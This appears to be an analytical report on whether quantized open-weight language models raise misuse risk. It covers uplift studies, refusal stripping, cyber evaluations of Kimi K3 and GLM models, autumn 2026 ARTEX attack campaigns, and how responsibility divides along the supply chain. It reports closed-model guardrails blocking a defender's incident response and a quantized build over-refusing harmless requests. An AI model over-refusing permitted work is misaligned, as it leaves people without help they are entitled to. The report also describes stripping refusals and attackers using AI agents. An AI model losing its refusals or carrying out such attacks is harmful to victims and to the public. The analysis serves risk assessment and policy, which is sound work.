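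Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on biology problems done at a computer. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. That comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

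Neither study is a perfect test of what a malicious person could do. Ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants alternated between working with and without models, while the other 47 worked in only one condition, and everyone knew which condition they were in. Some had experience testing models. Hong and colleagues' participants were mostly undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects.

The two results probably differ because laboratory work takes more than answering questions. A model can explain a procedure, but the novice still has to handle the equipment, notice when something goes wrong and describe it accurately. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so using a model well also takes skill. Benchmarks of biological knowledge probably overstate how much a model helps someone who has to make something physical.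 Computer intrusion has no laboratory stage, and models can do much of that work themselves.

Both studies used closed models from 2025, and neither included a quantized model. They show what models of that ability can add to a user's abilities when they answer, regardless of why they do.

### Dangerous knowledge and model size

Larger models know more that a malicious person could use. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They combined a model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology with its compliance rate on a separate set of dangerous requests:

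effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The multiple-choice questions are themselves harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the 1B model to about 85% for the 405B model, and removing the models' safeguards made little difference to it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while those without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

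The researchers call the difference between the two products the safety gap. The next table shows this gap, calculated from those rounded figures. The middle column represents a hypothetical quantized build that complies 10 points more often than the original.

| Model | Original (5% compliance) | Weakened build (15%) | Stripped copy (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 55% accuracy | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
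| 405B, 85% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The two models look almost equally safe with their refusals intact, but the larger one scores far higher without them. A test of refusals therefore can't show how much harm a model could do after someone removes them. The weakened build is much closer to the original than to the stripped copy.

The measure probably understates the advantage of size. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The 1B model beats that by 30 points and the 405B model by 60. Choosing an answer from a list is also much easier than guiding someone through a project, where one error can spoil everything that follows. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is only a proxy. It could also overstate the advantage if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones that stand in for them.

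The researchers stripped an 8-bit build of the 405B model because their toolkit couldn't alter the full-precision version on their eight data-centre processors. Stripping by further training lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by roughly 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models, but removing the refusal direction did not noticeably reduce quality. Someone who wants a stripped model therefore doesn't necessarily have to accept a much less capable one, although the single stripped copy of Llama 3.1 8B that Kharinaev and colleagues tested was less accurate than the original.

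### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an expert could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and then to do as well as possible at biology and cybersecurity. The training cut its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero without harming its general abilities.

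On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above human experts on those questions, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The refusals had hidden considerable knowledge, but not enough to replace a skilled scientist at practical work.

The altered model scored slightly higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and beat the open model DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model fell short of the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

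OpenAI's researchers judged that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. OpenAI had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also had better training methods than most attackers would. If anything, the comparison with open rivals overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't retrain the rivals as they had gpt-oss.

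That judgement depends on what was available in August 2025. Each new open model becomes part of the baseline for measuring the next one's marginal risk, so total risk could grow a lot over a series of releases even if each adds little. Anyone using the standard to assess open models in general therefore also needs a fixed baseline, such as a search engine.

### What open models can do in cyberattacks

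Tests of cyberattacks show how quickly the baseline has moved. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, which reported the results in July, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. In one test, models had to work through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours.

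| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | 17 |
| Most capable US models (closed) | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it, and there was no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if given initial access. That is a substantial gain in ability for a person who couldn't do any of the steps alone.

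In a second test, models had to turn known software flaws into working exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so in an average of 20. The institutes had only this exploit benchmark for Kimi K3, so their estimate of its overall ability is imprecise.

A stronger open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, arrived the next month. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it can build complete exploits without human help. Their employer, Anthropic, had restricted access to its own Claude Mythos Preview in April because that model could do the same. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on the exploit benchmark and Mythos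 Preview in 56. These figures aren't comparable with the institutes' results, since the set-ups seem to differ.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is a reason to look for other evidence. *Open-weight models*, a page from the independent research group Epoch AI, describes a test in October. GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each. Benchmark results evidently carry over to real-world use much more readily in computing than in biology.

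Defenders can use the same abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that its chief executive thinks defensive systems can block attacks on a huge scale. A critic replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. An estimate of marginal risk should subtract the defensive benefit, but no one has measured that benefit well enough.

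### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The lag is the time open models take to match a closed model's capabilities. A malicious user must wait roughly that long for a model as capable as today's best closed one whose refusals they can remove and which they can run without supervision.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day that a publicly available closed model matched its score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

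| Ability | Open model | Lag | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | 177 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Average of leading models since January | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Lee and Barry |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | July 2026 | AISI |

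The October cyber figure comes from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), and the July figure comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Its newer result suggests that the gap had narrowed. Lee and Barry used a different method and a newer model, so the two cyber rows don't show that it widened again.

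A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving fast. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on another general index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The biology trials are already out of date as a guide to open models, because with a lag of three to seven months, the best open models probably passed the general level of the trials' mid-2025 models by early 2026.

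### Small models in the audits, large models in the threat

Most audits of quantized builds cover small models, and even the largest model they compare with its full-precision version is about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3. The evidence that quantization can weaken refusals therefore mostly comes from different models than the evidence that open models can provide serious uplift.

Hardware separates these two groups. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a comparison by Mozilla in which the best open model for a single graphics processor scored 40 on a general index, 23 points below the top score. The best one for a single server scored 52.6, 10 points below the top. Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 processors, far more than a home user could afford, although anyone can rent access to it.

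Some of the audits suggest that quantization weakens refusals less in larger models. If so, the largest accidental losses would occur in the models that add the least to a malicious user's abilities. But no one has tested this on the models that matter most for serious misuse, and a small loss of refusals in a very capable model could be worse than a large loss in a weak one.

Open models may already refuse few cyberattack tasks. Kimi K3 attempted all of the offensive work in the institutes' tests despite its safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 declined most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused in ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state such a purpose. Quantizing such a model can't make it much more compliant with that kind of task.

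Lost refusals in a large model could matter more in biology. Refusals can withhold a lot of knowledge, as shown by the set of questions on which gpt-oss went from zero to above expert level when it stopped refusing. The American institute also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than US models did, though not always.

The institute's test of GLM-5.2 doesn't show whether quantization made the model refuse less. The institute ran an 8-bit build, which appears to be what Z.ai serves to customers, and reproduced the developer's science and mathematics scores to check that quantization hadn't damaged performance. That check didn't cover refusals. The institute also measured refusals on the 8-bit build, and those results are valid for that build, but there is no 16-bit figure to compare them with. Running the same biological questions at 16, 8 and 4 bits would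 show whether quantization makes a model of this size refuse less.

Even if quantization makes a model refuse less often, a partial loss of refusals is of limited use for a long project. Suppose someone needs ten answers and the original model refuses each request 90% of the time, independently of earlier attempts. They would need 100 attempts on average. A quantized build that refuses 80% of the time would reduce this to 50, and a copy stripped of its refusals that complies 95% of the time would reduce it to about 11. In reality, the original and quantized models would refuse some requests every time, which makes the stripped copy even more attractive.

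Small models are also catching up with large ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor lag the best models by a year or less. If that pattern held, models for home computers reached the general level of those in the biology trials by about the middle of 2026. Quantization contributes to this by letting a larger model fit into the same memory. The quantized model that someone runs at home may therefore be more capable, but less thoroughly tested, than the full-precision model they could otherwise have used.

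## Does cheap private use raise misuse, and what has been seen?

Quantization probably increases misuse more by letting people run capable models privately than by weakening refusals, at least among people who choose models stripped of refusals. This conclusion rests more on arithmetic and argument than on documented cases. Investigators documented many AI-assisted attacks in 2026, some using open models, but reports of these attacks focus on the tools and victims and rarely mention the model's precision.

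### Fitting 2.8 trillion parameters into less memory

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the memory formula gives these sizes:

- 16 bits: 2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 5.6 TB
- 4.5 bits: 2.8 trillion × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 1.6 TB
- 2 bits: 2.8 trillion × 2 ÷ 8 = 0.7 TB

The 16-bit figure is hypothetical for anyone outside Moonshot, because the company released the weights in MXFP4, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The release takes up 1.56 TB, so Moonshot had already shrunk the model by a factor of 3.6. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, has since made versions up to 2.6 times smaller than Moonshot's release, and lists their sizes in a guide also called *Kimi K3*. The bits per weight here are the file size divided by the number of parameters.

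| Build | File size | Bits per weight | Memory needed | Same top token as the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the release | 1,560 GB | 4.46 | 1.6 TB | – |
| 2-bit, larger | 861 GB | 2.46 | 880 GB | 90.4% |
| 2-bit, smaller | 711 GB | 2.03 | 726 GB | 84.1% |
| 1-bit, larger | 649 GB | 1.85 | 665 GB | 81.2% |
| 1-bit, smaller | 594 GB | 1.70 | 610 GB | 78.9% |

Dell lists a data-centre server with NVIDIA B300 processors as suitable for the full release of Kimi K3. For the smallest build, Unsloth suggests an NVIDIA DGX Station, a very powerful desktop machine, or an Apple Mac Studio connected to a second device with 128 GB of memory. In Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*, this build produced 36 tokens a second on four NVIDIA B200 processors. A computer with too little memory can still run the model by reading weights from disk, but much more slowly.

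Few home users own anything like this, but a small company or a well-funded criminal group could buy it and run the strongest open model of July 2026 on its own premises.

### What survives at one or two bits

The smallest Unsloth build's top token differs from the release's about one time in five. Many of those differences are harmless because several words would work equally well, and Unsloth calls the build surprisingly usable.

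*Kimi K3 GGUF*, from another converter, reports that a 330 GB build scored 94.5% on a coding test, the same as the full model. The build scored 79.5% on general knowledge, against 85% for the full model, and 92.5% on competition mathematics, against 96%. These scores need independent confirmation because they are the converter's own, and the converter has not yet explained how it made a file that works out at less than one bit per weight.

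Even if the scores are right, short tests may understate how much worse the smaller builds do on long projects. Suppose an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish 52% of its attempts (0.98³²). At 95%, it would finish only 19%. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack before Moonshot published the weights, so they did not test these smaller builds.

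Builds of similar size can also differ greatly in quality. Unsloth measured a perplexity of 2.58 for its 594 GB build and 54.56 for another converter's 619 GB build. Unsloth has an interest in making its rivals look bad, but a 21-fold gap suggests that the other build is nearly useless to anyone, including an attacker. One converter published a 2.67-bit build, also titled *Kimi K3 GGUF*, without enough hardware to run it, and relied on others to report whether it worked.

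Unsloth compares its builds by how well they predict text and gives no refusal rates. Readers can therefore see how much compression widens access to a model of this size, but not how it affects refusals.

### Wider access against weaker refusals

Compression affects far more people when the model is small. A 14-billion-parameter model needs 28 GB of memory at 16 bits, more than most home computers can spare, but 7 GB at 4 bits. In the SentinelLABS and Censys survey of open Ollama machines, reported by The Hacker News (2026), 72% of the formats recorded were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, which the researchers attributed to the amount of memory in ordinary hardware. Of the machines surveyed, 56% were on fixed telecom networks, which include home internet providers.

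Most people who run models themselves therefore seem to depend on quantization. Many could still have run a smaller model without it, since a computer that can hold a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits can hold one of about 3.5 billion parameters at 16 bits. So only some of them gain their first private model from quantization, while the others gain a better one.

A small calculation shows when access matters more than refusals. Suppose people send N harmful requests to models they run privately, and those models comply with a share c of them. If cheap builds increase the number of requests by a proportion a, they add N × a × c harmful answers. If rounding raises the compliance rate by d, it adds N × d. Wider access adds more when

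a > d ÷ c

If an ordinary model complies with 10% of harmful requests and a quantized build of it complies with 20%, d ÷ c is 1, so the number of requests would have to more than double before access became the larger effect. If a stripped model already complies with 95%, compression can raise that by at most 5 points, so access is the larger effect once requests grow by a little over 5%. Converters compress stripped models too, and accidental damage to refusals hardly matters for people who use those copies.

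The two effects also multiply. If requests triple from 1,000 to 3,000 and compliance doubles from 10% to 20%, harmful answers rise from 100 to 600. More requests alone would have raised them to 300, and weaker refusals alone to 200.

All these numbers are invented, and *a* is hard to estimate. It should include only requests that people would not otherwise have sent to a comparable model, and some new private users would have rented one from an inference provider instead. SentinelLABS counted machines and models, not harmful requests, so *a* can't be estimated from its survey.

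### What private use removes

A company that runs a model for its customers can supplement the model's own refusals by requiring accounts, keeping records, filtering requests and cutting off anyone who breaks its terms. Moonshot's model card reports results on a set of 80 coding tasks, some of them about cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task, and its service diverted 13 others to a fallback. OpenAI's cyber guard caught 10 of the tasks that Moonshot gave to GPT-5.6 Sol. These were benchmark tasks rather than attacks, so the results also show that filters can obstruct legitimate users. Someone running downloaded weights at home has none of these safeguards unless they add them, whether the weights are 16-bit or 4-bit.

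Model weights also cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded them. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and a related Anthropic model after hearing of a jailbreak, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). No government could do that to weights already on thousands of private disks. ARTEX, a free program that directs AI models to break into networks, was similarly hard to withdraw. Its developer took down the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

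In July, researchers told Axios that open models were giving attackers more options outside monitored services, and that underground markets were selling jailbroken and custom models (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, expects companies' guardrails to fail in the long term because smaller open models can run on people's own computers. He adds that murderous doctors are rare partly because the long training that teaches them how to poison people also instils a moral code. A privately run model gives people the knowledge without that training. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that many people would do harm if they had the skill, whereas most people without medical training don't want to poison anyone.

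Some private use can be traced and stopped. Someone who rents processors to run Kimi K3 leaves a payment record, and the rental company can close the account. Some privately run models are also open to outsiders. SentinelLABS found a core of about 23,000 Ollama machines that stayed reachable over many scans, and around 5,000 capable ones that were online 87% of the time on average. Nearly half of all the machines it recorded offered models that could call tools, which can include running code. A stranger can send work to such a machine without an account while its owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network for 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method, so there may be nobody to complain to. It showed that outsiders could exploit these machines but didn't measure how many did.

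### The attacks of autumn 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen significantly since September. The attackers used *agentic frameworks*, programs like ARTEX that give a model hacking tools and let it plan and carry out attacks. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, they paired these frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to AI services. Some attacks breached systems or took services offline, but none used a new vulnerability. This is close to the NCSC's earlier forecast that AI tools would increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners hadn't installed security fixes.

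On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar frameworks, which made attackers faster without changing their techniques (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns that had targeted government, police and critical infrastructure since at least October. It listed 102 internet addresses connected with the activity (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), but named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

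Security companies have published more about individual campaigns. CrowdStrike tracked Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group that began using ARTEX on 17 October and attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine of them. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek, along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

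DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells access to them, so Vapor Panda's use of DeepSeek doesn't show whether it ran its own copy. Two details hint that it didn't. The summary of CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) mentions DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM", which suggests that CrowdStrike also considers DeepSeek a commercial service. The planning agents also read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion, or almost 1,500 tokens a second if spread evenly over all 11 days. Agents reread the same material constantly, and software can save much of that work, but the volume suggests a data centre more than a quantized model on someone's desk.

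A smaller campaign looks more like private use. Kaspersky described Chinese-speaking attackers who used a framework called CyberStrikeAI against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. Help Net Security reports that the model ran on the attackers' own server and sent commands to a simple program on the victim's network. If the weights were on that server, the attackers had the same reason as anyone else to use a quantized build, which needs less memory. But the server may only have passed requests to a model somewhere else.

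Microsoft has seen Chinese and North Korean state groups and financially motivated criminals adopt ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). In one case, an agent went from searching public code for passwords to taking data from a secure store in five minutes. The same article reports that the NCSC found current frameworks noisy and therefore easier to detect, though future ones may not be.

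The clearest reports of altered open models concern Russia. The NCSC says Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models for their intelligence needs instead of developing their own (ITPro, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*).

### Terrorist plots

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's tracker listed more than 30 cases in which someone used AI for practical help with a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 different tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths, though those deaths might have happened without AI. The totals aren't broken down by open or closed model, or by quantized or original build. Cases tend to become public only when they reach court, months or years later, so few of them can involve this year's open models.

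None of this has yet produced the kind of attack that worries governments most. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026) treats a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI as a future event and makes nine falsifiable predictions about it.

### Would a refusal have stopped them?

No public evidence establishes that a quantized build was used in any of the cases below. The last column is a judgement based on the circumstances.

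| Case | Open model? | Stripped or retrained? | Could a refusal have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the UK since September | Some | Not known | Not for long, since attackers had several sources of models |
| Campaigns in the FBI warning | Not known | Not known | Can't tell |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek, perhaps as a paid service | Not known | Might have caused a delay |
| CyberStrikeAI | Not known | Not known | Not the initial break-in, which people did by hand |
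| Russian hackers | Yes | Retrained, though perhaps not to remove refusals | Unlikely |
| Terrorism tracker | Not known | Not known | Perhaps in some cases |

Vapor Panda gave its model at least one good reason to refuse when, in an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a key for the internal network and said it came from an email leak. A refusal at that point would have caused some delay. But ARTEX can connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and to any service with an OpenAI-style interface, so the operator could have switched to another model within minutes. Programs for running models at home offer that interface too.

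Refusals are also a weak barrier to this sort of work, because finding an exposed password or testing a server for a known flaw is routine for a security tester. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused an exploit-building task when nobody stated a malicious purpose. The attacker's advantage comes from speed, low cost and freedom from monitoring.

One refusal could matter more when the plotter has no accomplices and little technical knowledge, because such a person is less likely to have a second model ready. The tracker's totals can't show how often that happened.

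Known cases are also skewed toward those that someone could observe. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to a disclosure in September that people had used Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. A company can search its own logs for such use. If the same people had run a model on their own computer, investigators would have needed the computer, or transcripts like those CrowdStrike recovered from Vapor Panda.

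The lack of confirmed cases involving quantized builds is poor evidence that such cases are rare. 4-bit files were common in the Ollama survey, so an attacker who ran an open model on ordinary hardware probably ran a quantized one. But the attacker would probably have chosen that build because it fitted in memory, and its refusals may or may not have weakened.

### Defenders run open models too

Private use has helped defenders for some of the same reasons. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. The company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with a leading American closed model, but its guardrails blocked the work. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own infrastructure to go through more than 17,000 log entries. Hugging Face complained that closed models can't distinguish someone responding to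 an attack from the attacker. The company didn't know at the time which model the attacker was using.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that a security team can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code, or have its account flagged, during an incident. Delangue opposes restrictions on open models, which Hugging Face's business depends on, but this was a real case of over-refusal at a bad moment. Forlini doesn't say at what precision Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2. A team with less hardware would need a quantized build, and rounding could make the model refuse more of the team's requests. Kaya's default 4-bit build of Llama 3.2 3B refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, as a defender's questions often do.

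Open models can also make it cheaper to look for weaknesses before attackers find them. The security company A Security hid 14 vulnerabilities in each of several specially built web applications and gave seven models the same 100 leads to investigate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports these results:

| Model | Vulnerabilities found per run | Cost per confirmed finding |
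|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 93% | $0.81 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 86% | $10.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 86% | $9.54 |

The most expensive closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $31.85 per finding. A full scan would cost more, because these figures leave out other parts of it. A Security ran DeepSeek through an inference provider, so its low price didn't depend on private hardware, and attackers can buy the same service. DeepSeek strayed outside its assigned lead at least 4.5% of the time, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. Criminals have little reason to care about this, but a defender's agent that strays may touch systems it has no permission to test.

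## How should responsibility be divided among developer, converter, host, deployer and user?

A firm that offers an untested quantized model to the public usually deserves more blame for a harmful answer than the developer, converter or host, because it had the last chance to check the model and could have done so easily. The others still share some responsibility. A converter who hasn't tested a build's refusals should at least say so, and a developer who expects most people to run quantized copies should test a few. These are moral and practical judgements, and the law may divide responsibility differently.

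### Grounds for blame

"Responsible" can mean that someone caused a harm, that preventing it was their job, or that they deserve blame for it. A converter who rounds a model's weights may cause a loss of refusals and deserve no blame, if nobody in that position could have known. Four questions help to decide how much blame a person deserves:

- Did they control a choice that led to the harm?
- Did they know about the risk, or should they have known?
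- Could they have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost?
- Did they benefit from taking the risk?

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list: contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It leaves out benefit, which is the weakest of the four grounds discussed here because a hobbyist who earns nothing can still be careless. But it seems fair to expect more checking from a company that makes money from a model than from someone who shares files for free.

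| Actor | Control | Knowledge | Cost of prevention | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and release | Knows how the original refuses and that people will quantize it | Low for a few common formats, prohibitive for every build | Sales, reputation, wider use |
| Converter | Method, bit width, calibration text and publication | Knows how they made the file, but often not how it refuses | Low for one build, higher for hundreds | Little for most hobbyists, more for companies |
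| Host | Listing, labelling and removal | Little about any one file until someone reports it | Low for labels, high for testing every file | Traffic and paid services |
| Deployer | Choice of build, settings, filters and audience | Knows the product and its likely users, and can test the build | Low compared with running the product | Revenue or savings |
| User | The request and what they do with the answer | Knows their own purpose | Usually none | Whatever they wanted from the answer |

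Reed and colleagues cite an argument by Fraser and Suzor that accountability makes sense only when one party has both knowledge and control. Quantization often divides knowledge and control between parties. The developer knows how the model learned to refuse, but the converter makes the quantized build and may know nothing about its refusals. The deployer knows who will use the chatbot but may not know how the converter made the file.

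Some converters can't claim that the risk was unforeseeable. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey of conversion methods, warns that safety results for a full-precision model don't automatically carry over to a low-bit copy. Li and colleagues also recommend testing safety again after compression. A company that converts models commercially should know this. A hobbyist who follows the llama.cpp instructions will find advice about measuring how well the model predicts text, and may reasonably think that is enough.

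A converter should test a particular build's refusals even though nobody can yet predict how much they will change. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about AI agents and negligence, argues that a harm isn't unforeseeable merely because the path to it was new or obscure. Similarly, a converter can know that rounding errors might affect refusals without knowing which errors matter.

Refusal testing takes less work overall if the converter tests a build once and shares the results than if every firm using it runs the same test. If a basic test takes two hours and 40 firms use the build, separate tests would take 80 hours. Each firm still has to check its own set-up, because its instructions and sampling settings can change how the model responds. The developer would find it much harder to test every build, since anyone can publish another one at any time.

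### Why responsibility goes missing

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how hard it is to hold anyone accountable when many organisations contribute to a system, which scholars call the problem of "many hands". The paper draws on interviews by Widder and Nafus, who found that engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, where each participant can plausibly blame another.

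*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. This makes responsibility harder to divide, and it can be hard even to work out where to intervene.

Suppose the converter, host and deployer each had an independent 50% chance of catching a badly damaged build if they checked it. If all three checked, 12.5% of such builds would get through (0.5³), but if each skipped the check because it assumed another had done it, all of them would get through. Each may therefore deserve full blame for skipping a check it should have made, rather than a share of some fixed amount of blame.

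*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) revisits four barriers to accountability for software: many hands, treating failures as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. A converter could easily describe lost refusals as a side effect of rounding, even though someone chose the method and decided to publish the result.

Sometimes nobody can identify who developed or deployed an AI system. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4% of the incidents in a database of AI harms. Four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes, so the figure is weak evidence about language models. But many converters publish under account names, and a person harmed by a converted model's output may have no practical way to contact the converter.

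Hobbyists may also feel they can't do much about misuse. *That's important, but* (2023) mentions an interview study in which contributors to open-source deepfake software felt unable to control how people used it. Converters can fairly say the same of their builds, but they do choose how to make the files and what to tell people about them.

### Should responsibility follow control?

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that people should answer for the choices they controlled. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for its own decisions, such as how it handles a report of a security flaw.

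Buytaert compares AI with driving. Manufacturers must build cars to safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many US states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if that customer later injures someone. Applied to AI, this approach would make model creators responsible for testing and release, distributors for provenance and file integrity, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

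That list omits converters, but by Buytaert's own principle they should be on it, because they choose the conversion method and decide whether to publish. The distributor's duties wouldn't address lost refusals, because a build that has lost most of them can still be an exact copy of the converter's file and be correctly labeled with the model it came from.

Control also doesn't settle how far back responsibility should extend, because the deployer, converter and developer all had some control over the outcome. The deployer could have chosen another build, the converter could have kept this one private, and the developer could have withheld the weights. Buytaert accepts that control isn't the only consideration. These choices also differ in what each party knew and how much would be lost by choosing otherwise. Refusing to release any open model would sacrifice a great deal to prevent one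 bad chatbot.

For this reason, Buytaert would rarely let governments block a release. They would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with what people can already use, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A quantized build with weak refusals would almost never meet that standard if a copy of the same model with its refusals removed were already available.

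### Duties along the whole chain

Others want specific duties for everyone who handles a model. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) reports on a workshop held by GitHub and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. The report's map of the industry includes "model adapters and optimizers", which includes people who make open models run on different hardware, and therefore converters.

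One proposal describes 15 measures and assigns a lead for each. Developers lead on safety testing, with support from adapters and app developers. Adapters and app developers share the lead on safeguards for particular uses, and hosts lead on moderating the models they store. Having developers lead on testing works badly for quantization, because a developer can't test a build that someone else will make later.

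Srikumar and colleagues also distinguish intentional misuse from reckless use, which comes from mistaken or uninformed choices. Most converters and deployers of weakened builds are probably reckless at worst. Better information and a simple test could change what they do, but would have little effect on someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse.

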